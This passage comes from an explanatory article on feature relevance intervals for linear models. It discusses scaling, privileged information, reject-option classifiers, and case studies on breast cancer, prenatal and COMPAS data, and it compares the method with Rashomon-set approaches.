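| Newthyroid | 215 | 5 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Pasture | 36 | 25 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 6.0 |
| Squash-stored | 52 | 51 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Squash-unstored | 52 | 52 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| TAE | 151 | 54 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Winequality-red | 1,599 | 11 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

FRI selected more features than the Elastic Net on six datasets, as expected of a method that keeps redundant features. It selected fewer on Squash-stored, Squash-unstored and TAE, where either the Elastic Net kept useless features or FRI missed useful ones. The counts are not enough to tell which.

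Some of the counts also come from poor models. On Newthyroid, which has three classes, the 2019 model had an average error of 0.667 with no variation between runs. A model that always predicts the middle class gets exactly this error. It is hard to see what "weakly relevant" means for a model that has learned nothing. The 2020 article reports a much lower error of 0.043 on this dataset but repeats the 2019 feature counts to the decimal, so those counts probably come from the earlier experiments.

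### How large the data can be

Pfannschmidt and colleagues tested how the method scales by increasing the number of examples from 10 to 10,000 with 20 features, and the number of features from 10 to 500 with 500 examples. They conclude that it suits small and medium-sized problems. Beyond about 10,000 examples or 500 features, they recommend running the linear programs on several processors. Still larger datasets need a faster implementation or a filter that removes some features first. They estimate theoretically that the time to solve one linear program grows at most with the number of examples to the power 2.5, so doubling the examples can multiply that time by up to 5.7.

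However, if a filter drops one of two redundant features, FRI can no longer show that either could replace the other.

### Privileged information

Some information is available when a model is trained but not when it is used. For example, a hospital may have biopsy results for past patients but want to avoid biopsies for new ones. Vapnik and Vashist introduced the term "learning using privileged information" for this situation in 2009. They compared the extra information to a teacher's comments, which help a student learn but are unavailable during the exam.

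In the version that Pfannschmidt and colleagues use, the comments concern how difficult each training example is. The ordinary model can give any example as much slack as it needs, at a cost. Here the slack has to be a linear function of the example's privileged features x*:

χ = w*_χ·x* + d_χ and ξ = w*_ξ·x* + d_ξ,

where both values must be at least zero. If blurred scans are hard to grade, for instance, a privileged feature that records blur can give those scans more slack, and they then pull less on the weights of the regular features. The training objective also penalises the privileged weights, with a constant γ that sets how strongly. For a new example, the model computes its score from the regular features alone.

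Strictly speaking, a privileged feature is therefore always irrelevant to prediction. Its relevance interval describes how much it can or must contribute to explaining which training examples are difficult. The features useful for this can include some that have no connection to the label and exclude some that would predict it well.

This formulation replaces the ordinary slack variables entirely with slack functions. If all privileged weights are zero, these functions are constant, and every example gets as much slack as the worst one needs. A single outlier could then greatly increase the total slack penalty. An earlier method by Tang, Tino and others avoids this by keeping ordinary slack variables alongside the privileged function.

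Each privileged feature has two weights, one in the function χ and one in the function ξ. It is strongly relevant if every good model uses it in at least one of them. To check this, Pfannschmidt and colleagues find the smallest absolute weight in each function separately and take the larger result. This misses a strongly relevant feature when some good models use it only in χ and others only in ξ, because both minima are then zero. For the upper end of the interval, they solve four linear programs, one for each function and sign. With the two for the minima, that makes six per privileged feature.

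They tested the method on eight synthetic datasets with 200 examples each. In six of them, the regular features contained as much noise as signal, and the privileged features were clean versions of them. In the other two, the privileged features were pure noise. FRI had an F1 score of 1.00 everywhere except on the privileged features of one dataset, where it scored 0.99. The Elastic Net stand-in, which received all features as one set, scored between 0.40 and 0.93 on the regular features and between 0.69 and 1.00 on the privileged ones.

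This comparison favours FRI, because a method that can use the clean features for prediction doesn't need their noisy versions, so dropping many of them was correct for the Elastic Net's own task. The tests also measure only which features FRI selects, not whether the privileged information made the models more accurate or reduced the number of examples they needed.

Another example shows more directly what it means for a privileged feature to be relevant. Pfannschmidt and colleagues generated 400 data points with three strongly relevant and three irrelevant features and divided them into four groups of 100. They added noise to the first relevant feature in one group (standard deviation 0.1), the second in another (0.5) and the third in a third group (2), and left the fourth group unchanged. Each of three privileged features contained the noise added to one of the noisy groups.

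FRI classified all regular and privileged features correctly, and privileged features that recorded stronger noise were more relevant. This makes sense because strong noise pushes more examples across a threshold and so explains more of the slack. The result comes from a single constructed example, and Pfannschmidt and colleagues found no public benchmark for testing on real data. The FRI package supports privileged information for classification and ordinary regression as well as for ordinal data.

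### Classifiers that may decline to answer

When errors have serious consequences, a classifier can pass uncertain cases to a human or request further tests. Göpfert and colleagues computed relevance intervals for such classifiers in 2017. In their setting, the loss is 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for an error and r for a rejected case, where r is between 0 and ½. With r = 0.2, predicting has a lower expected loss than rejecting only if the probability of an error is below 20%.

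This cost jumps between fixed values, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Göpfert and colleagues use a substitute by Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008). For an example with label y (+1 or −1) and score s = w·x + b, the loss is

max(0, 1 − ys) + ((1 − 2r)/r) · max(0, −ys).

The first part is the usual slack, and the second is an extra penalty for scores on the wrong side. With r = 0.2, this penalty has a factor of 3. A correct but uncertain example with ys = 0.5 then has a loss of 0.5, while a misclassified example with ys = −0.5 has a loss of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The classifier predicts the sign of s if |s| exceeds r and rejects the example otherwise.

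Changing feature j alone can turn a prediction of one class into a prediction of the other only if the change is at least 2r/|wⱼ|, because the score must cross the whole rejection zone. A smaller change can at most turn a prediction into a rejection or the reverse.

The baseline minimises this loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, which spreads weight over correlated features. For each feature, Göpfert and colleagues then find the smallest and largest |wⱼ| among all models whose L1 norm and total loss are no higher than the baseline's, with no tolerance δ.

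They tried this on three toy datasets with two features, both noisy measurements of the same quantity. In two of the datasets, the noise grew towards the boundary between the classes, as it might when borderline patients are harder to measure. In the third, few examples lay near the boundary. The intervals showed when one measurement was enough. When the first feature was noisier than the second, for instance, no good model could rely on the first alone.

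More importantly, the models at the ends of the intervals mostly predicted the same classes but rejected very different points, although their loss was no higher than the baseline's. Two positive examples with feature values (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) show how this happens. With r = 0.2 and no offset, the scores and losses are as follows.

| Weights | Score of (0.1, 0.9) | Score of (0.9, 0.1) | Total loss | Rejected |
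|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | neither |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | (0.1, 0.9) |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) |

All three models have the same norm and the same substitute loss, but the first has a true cost of 0 and the others 0.2 each. Which patient would be sent for further tests also depends on which feature the model uses. Features that look interchangeable in the intervals may therefore affect patients differently. Göpfert and colleagues showed the effect only in plots, without counting the rejected points, and left the true cost of such models to future work.

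## What the intervals explain that a single model does not

A linear classifier's weights are enough to explain why that classifier flagged a patient. Relevance intervals help with questions about the disease itself by showing what all good linear models have in common and where they differ. Three case studies in the Bielefeld papers show what users can learn from the intervals and what mistakes they can make.

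### Breast cancer: replaceable one at a time

The Wisconsin diagnostic data describe cell nuclei from malignant and benign tissue samples with 30 features. These are the mean, standard error and "worst" value of ten properties, such as radius, texture and area.

In 2018, Göpfert and colleagues found that all 30 features were weakly relevant. To check that no single feature was essential, they trained a classifier on each subset of 29 features, and performance was no worse than with all 30. They then repeated the analysis separately on the means, the standard errors and the worst values. The F1 scores below measure how well the model classifies tissue samples, not how well a method selects features.

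| Features used | F1 score | Strongly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.959 | none |
| Ten means | 0.958 | none |
| Ten standard errors | 0.889 | standard error of the area |
| Ten worst values | 0.943 | worst texture |

Worst texture is replaceable when the other 29 features are available, but not when only the worst values are available. A feature's class therefore depends on which other features are in the dataset and on the baseline, which changes with them. For example, the standard error of the area is indispensable only for matching a baseline that is clearly worse than the one with all features.

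The means alone do almost as well as the full set, so a laboratory could drop 20 features at once. The 30 intervals could not have shown this, because they all start at zero.

A year later, Pfannschmidt and colleagues reported an average of 4.0 strongly and 11.6 weakly relevant features on breast cancer data. They mention 569 patients and 32 markers, which match the 569 rows and 32 columns of the public Wisconsin file, so the data are almost certainly the same as in the earlier study. Two of the columns hold an identification number and the diagnosis, which leaves 30 features. About 14 of these were therefore irrelevant, whereas the earlier study found no irrelevant features.

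Several differences between the studies could explain this. The 2019 study replaced the fixed cutoff of 2018 with the stricter threshold from shuffled features.

The 2019 figures are also averages over 50 random resamples, each drawn with replacement and 70% of the size of the original data. Each resample contains only about half of the patients and has its own baseline. An average of 4.0 could mean the same four features every time or different ones. For datasets with unequal classes, Pfannschmidt and colleagues also added synthetic examples of the rarer class and removed examples that conflicted with their neighbours. This can make the classes easier to separate, which lowers the baseline's slack and changes which models count as good.

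Finally, a classifier may not need a strongly relevant feature for accuracy. Because FRI's tolerance is small, a feature counts as strongly relevant even if models without it all exceed the limit on norm or slack only slightly. Four strongly relevant features are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that dropping any one feature did no harm.

### Prenatal tests: which features can go together

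The second case uses data from prenatal examinations in London for early diagnosis of chromosomal abnormalities such as trisomy 21, the cause of Down syndrome. The 18 features include gestational age in days and crown-rump length, the length of the fetus on ultrasound. FRI classed both as weakly relevant, so each is dispensable on its own.

Pfannschmidt and colleagues then fixed the weight of gestational age at the lower end of its interval and recomputed the other intervals. Crown-rump length became strongly relevant. Because a fetus grows with age, a model can predict well without one of the two measurements, but not without both.

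The original intervals could not show which features a model can drop together, because their lower ends come from different models. Suppose features A and B are copies of one signal, C and D are copies of another, and all four have the interval [0, 1]. A model can drop A and C together, but not A and B.

Constraining a feature's weight is easy because a linear program can take additional constraints. To avoid using the weight's absolute value, FRI keeps the sign that the feature has in the baseline model. If the user fixes the weight above zero, the search therefore leaves out good models in which the sign is reversed.

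However, setting one feature to its minimum reveals only pairs of substitutes. In a simulated example with three perfectly correlated features, Pfannschmidt and colleagues set one to its minimum, and the intervals of the other two did not change, since each could still replace the other. When they set it to its maximum instead, the intervals of the other two fell to zero. But every other interval also shrank to a single value, because the maximum used up the allowed norm and the model could no longer vary. On real data with imperfect correlations, it could be hard to tell which intervals shrank because the features are substitutes and which shrank because the norm was used up.

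In a group of ten substitutes, a user would have to set nine to zero before the tenth became strongly relevant. Trying all combinations quickly becomes impractical, and an automatic grouping function was still only planned in 2019.

### Criminal records: sex and ethnicity

COMPAS is a commercial score used in US courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published data on people in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the score was biased against Black defendants. In their 2020 article, Pfannschmidt and colleagues applied the ordinal version of FRI to 11,757 of these records. They do not name the label, but it is probably the COMPAS risk category, since one of the inputs is whether the person reoffended.

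Pfannschmidt and colleagues used ten features, which became 20 columns because each category of sex, ethnicity, age group and charge got its own. The number of prior charges and the youngest age group were strongly relevant. Both sexes and three of the six ethnic categories (African-American, Caucasian and Native American) were weakly relevant. The model was 66.73% accurate with the ethnic categories and 65.99% without them. They call the drop insignificant but report no test or measure of variation.

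In the text they call the three ethnic categories weakly relevant, but in the figure caption they write that ethnicity is "not a relevant factor". This is a contradiction, because by their own definition a weakly relevant feature is relevant. The results support the narrower conclusion that no single ethnic category is indispensable and that a model without any of them is nearly as accurate.

When Pfannschmidt and colleagues removed ethnicity, juvenile offences and violent reoffending became relevant. They welcome this because these features seem more pertinent and less likely to repeat a social bias. But removing columns cannot by itself make another feature relevant. Every model without ethnicity was already possible, with weights of zero on the ethnic columns. If the limits stay the same, excluding the models that use ethnicity can lower a feature's maximum weight but never raise it. The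 change must therefore come from the new baseline, which leads to different limits, or from a new threshold.

The result for sex is partly due to how sex was coded. After standardisation, the "female" column is the negative of the "male" column, so a weight of 0.3 on one has the same effect as −0.3 on the other. Any good model can move all its weight for sex from one column to the other without changing its norm or slack. Both intervals therefore start at zero and have the same upper end, even if every good model needs information about sex. A single column for sex would avoid the problem.

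The effect is weaker with three or more categories, because replacing one column requires putting weight on several others, which usually increases the norm. This is how one of the three age groups could still be strongly relevant.

The small loss of accuracy also does not show that the model no longer uses information about ethnicity. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which people who have committed a crime are more likely to reoffend, whatever their race or age, but young or Black people are more likely to be found guilty. Race, age and criminal record are then partial substitutes, and a good model could rely mainly on any of them. Deleting race would reduce accuracy only slightly because the criminal record already reflects it. One could check this directly in the Broward County data by trying to predict ethnicity from the remaining 14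 columns.

Pfannschmidt and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own linear models and make no claim about the tools that courts use.

### Linear models, weights and causes

The method's clearest limit is its restriction to linear models. Göpfert and colleagues argue that the approach carries over to any type of model with an efficient way to control its error and an accepted measure of relevance. Pfannschmidt and Hammer are more cautious, writing that the optimisation problems would no longer be convex for nonlinear models, so a solver could get stuck before reaching the true ends of an interval.

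Their nonlinear method, called Squamish, therefore doesn't compute intervals and only classifies features as strongly relevant, weakly relevant or irrelevant. It first uses Boruta to find all relevant features. It then fits a second random forest in which every tree can choose among all features. This forest tends to use mainly a few features from each redundant group, and the method keeps those whose importance exceeds that of shuffled features. It removes each of these in turn and refits the forest. If the loss changes more than it does with useless features, the method classifies the removed feature as strongly relevant. It classifies all other relevant features as weakly relevant.

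Squamish extends the distinction between strongly and weakly relevant features to nonlinear problems, but not yet reliably. On the nonlinear data where FRI recognised only 16% of the strongly relevant features, Squamish recognised 82%. But it found only 51% of the weakly relevant ones, and more than half of the features it classified as weakly relevant were not. On linear data it was less accurate than FRI, and about a quarter of the features it classified as strongly relevant were not.

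Another limit is that a weight may not measure what users mean by relevance. An alternative is model reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define as

MR = (expected loss after switching the feature's values between random examples) / (expected loss on the original data).

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that switching doubles its loss. Some authors use the difference between the two losses instead of the ratio.

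Dong and Rudin show that two linear models can give a feature the same weight and still rely on it to different degrees. For squared error and two features with mean zero, the difference version for X2 is

2w₂(Cov(Y, X2) − w₁Cov(X1, X2)).

Suppose X2 has a covariance of 0.8 with the target and 0.5 with X1, and two models both have w₂ = 0.5. Switching X2 raises the error by 0.7 in the model with w₁ = 0.2, but by only 0.4 in the model with w₁ = 0.8, because that model gets more of the information in X2 from X1.

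Unlike a weight, reliance stays the same if a feature changes units. Weights have the advantage of leading to linear programs, which can be solved exactly. Since a weight of zero also means no reliance, the choice of measure matters more for the size of an interval than for determining whether some good model can do without the feature.

The tolerance δ and the constant C also affect every interval, so users can repeat the analysis with other values to see which classes change. Pfannschmidt and colleagues note that the intervals are generally not consistent estimates of a "true" weight, meaning they need not converge to it as the data grow. To estimate that weight, they advise fitting a new model with a penalty on squared weights after selecting the features.

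The intervals do not identify causes, which is their most important limit for medical research. In their 2019 paper, Pfannschmidt and colleagues present FRI as a tool "to support the finding of causal features in biomedical experiments". FRI can provide candidates for such experiments, but its linear programs use only the measured values and the labels. In the breast cancer data, for example, irregular nuclei are a sign of a tumour, so a feature that describes them can be indispensable for diagnosis without being a cause of the disease.

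Fisher and colleagues prove a link between model reliance and the effect of a treatment, but under strong conditions. The model must give the true average outcome for each combination of treatment and other features. Among people with the same other features, treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it, and some must be treated and others not. A good fit to the data does not show that these conditions hold.

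### Other ways to compare good models

Other researchers, mostly statisticians and computer scientists in the United States, have separately studied the same question using model reliance instead of weights. They call the set of good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

Fisher and colleagues consider the set of all models of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. The reference can be something that was not trained, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within this set. It is the closest counterpart to a relevance interval and has the same weakness with redundant features, since a wide range for one feature does not show which other feature can replace it.

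They give procedures for linear regression and for kernel regression, which can model nonlinear relationships by predicting from an example's similarity to reference points. They leave the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

They too studied the Broward County records, using kernel models that predict the COMPAS score. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. If so, the range gives information about a proprietary model that nobody outside the company can inspect. The FRI analysis includes no comparable inference from its own models to COMPAS.

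Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version that switches a feature's values only between examples that agree on the other features. If a feature exactly copies another, this switching changes nothing, so its reliance is 1 in every model. Conditioning changes what the range measures from how much a model could use a feature to what only that feature can contribute.

Dong and Rudin address the problem seen in the prenatal data. They record how much each good model relies on every feature as a single point, and these points form a variable importance cloud. When the cloud is plotted for two features, a downward slope indicates that they are substitutes, because models that rely less on one rely more on the other. In the prenatal case, such a plot could have shown the link between gestational age and crown-rump length without trial constraints. However, 30 features require 435 plots,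 and plots of pairs can still miss groups of three or more. For logistic regression, Dong and Rudin also have to approximate the set of good models by sampling, whereas FRI's linear programs find the extremes directly.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) notes that analysts can also look at the distribution of a feature's importance across good models, citing Donnelly and colleagues (2023), who developed the Rashomon importance distribution. A distribution shows whether most good models give the feature a weight near 0 or near 1, while an interval from 0 to 1 is the same in both cases.

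Recent work applies the idea to more types of model. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects many good sparse models, which each use only a few features, and counts how often each feature appears. In one test, feature 599 appeared in place of the expected feature 600 and had a similar importance score, which suggests that the two are nearly interchangeable. In the Bielefeld terminology, both would be weakly relevant.

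*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how misleading a single model's feature ranking can be. The study ranked features by how much the trees' performance dropped without each one. It then used rank correlation to compare the rankings from the best tree and the best 100 trees with a ranking from 10,000 trees. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

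| Dataset | Best tree alone | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| banknote | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |

On two of these datasets, the best tree's ranking was almost unrelated or slightly opposed to the larger set's ranking. On the other two, it was a reasonable guide to the larger set's ranking. This comparison measures only how well the rankings agree, so it doesn't show whether either is correct.

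*CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares good models across several model types. On one task, the importance values agreed across models in this mixed set. A set of only decision trees included some that predicted worse than a constant guess, and some features had negative importance, meaning scrambling them improved the predictions. FRI has a similar problem when its baseline fits poorly, as in the thyroid example.
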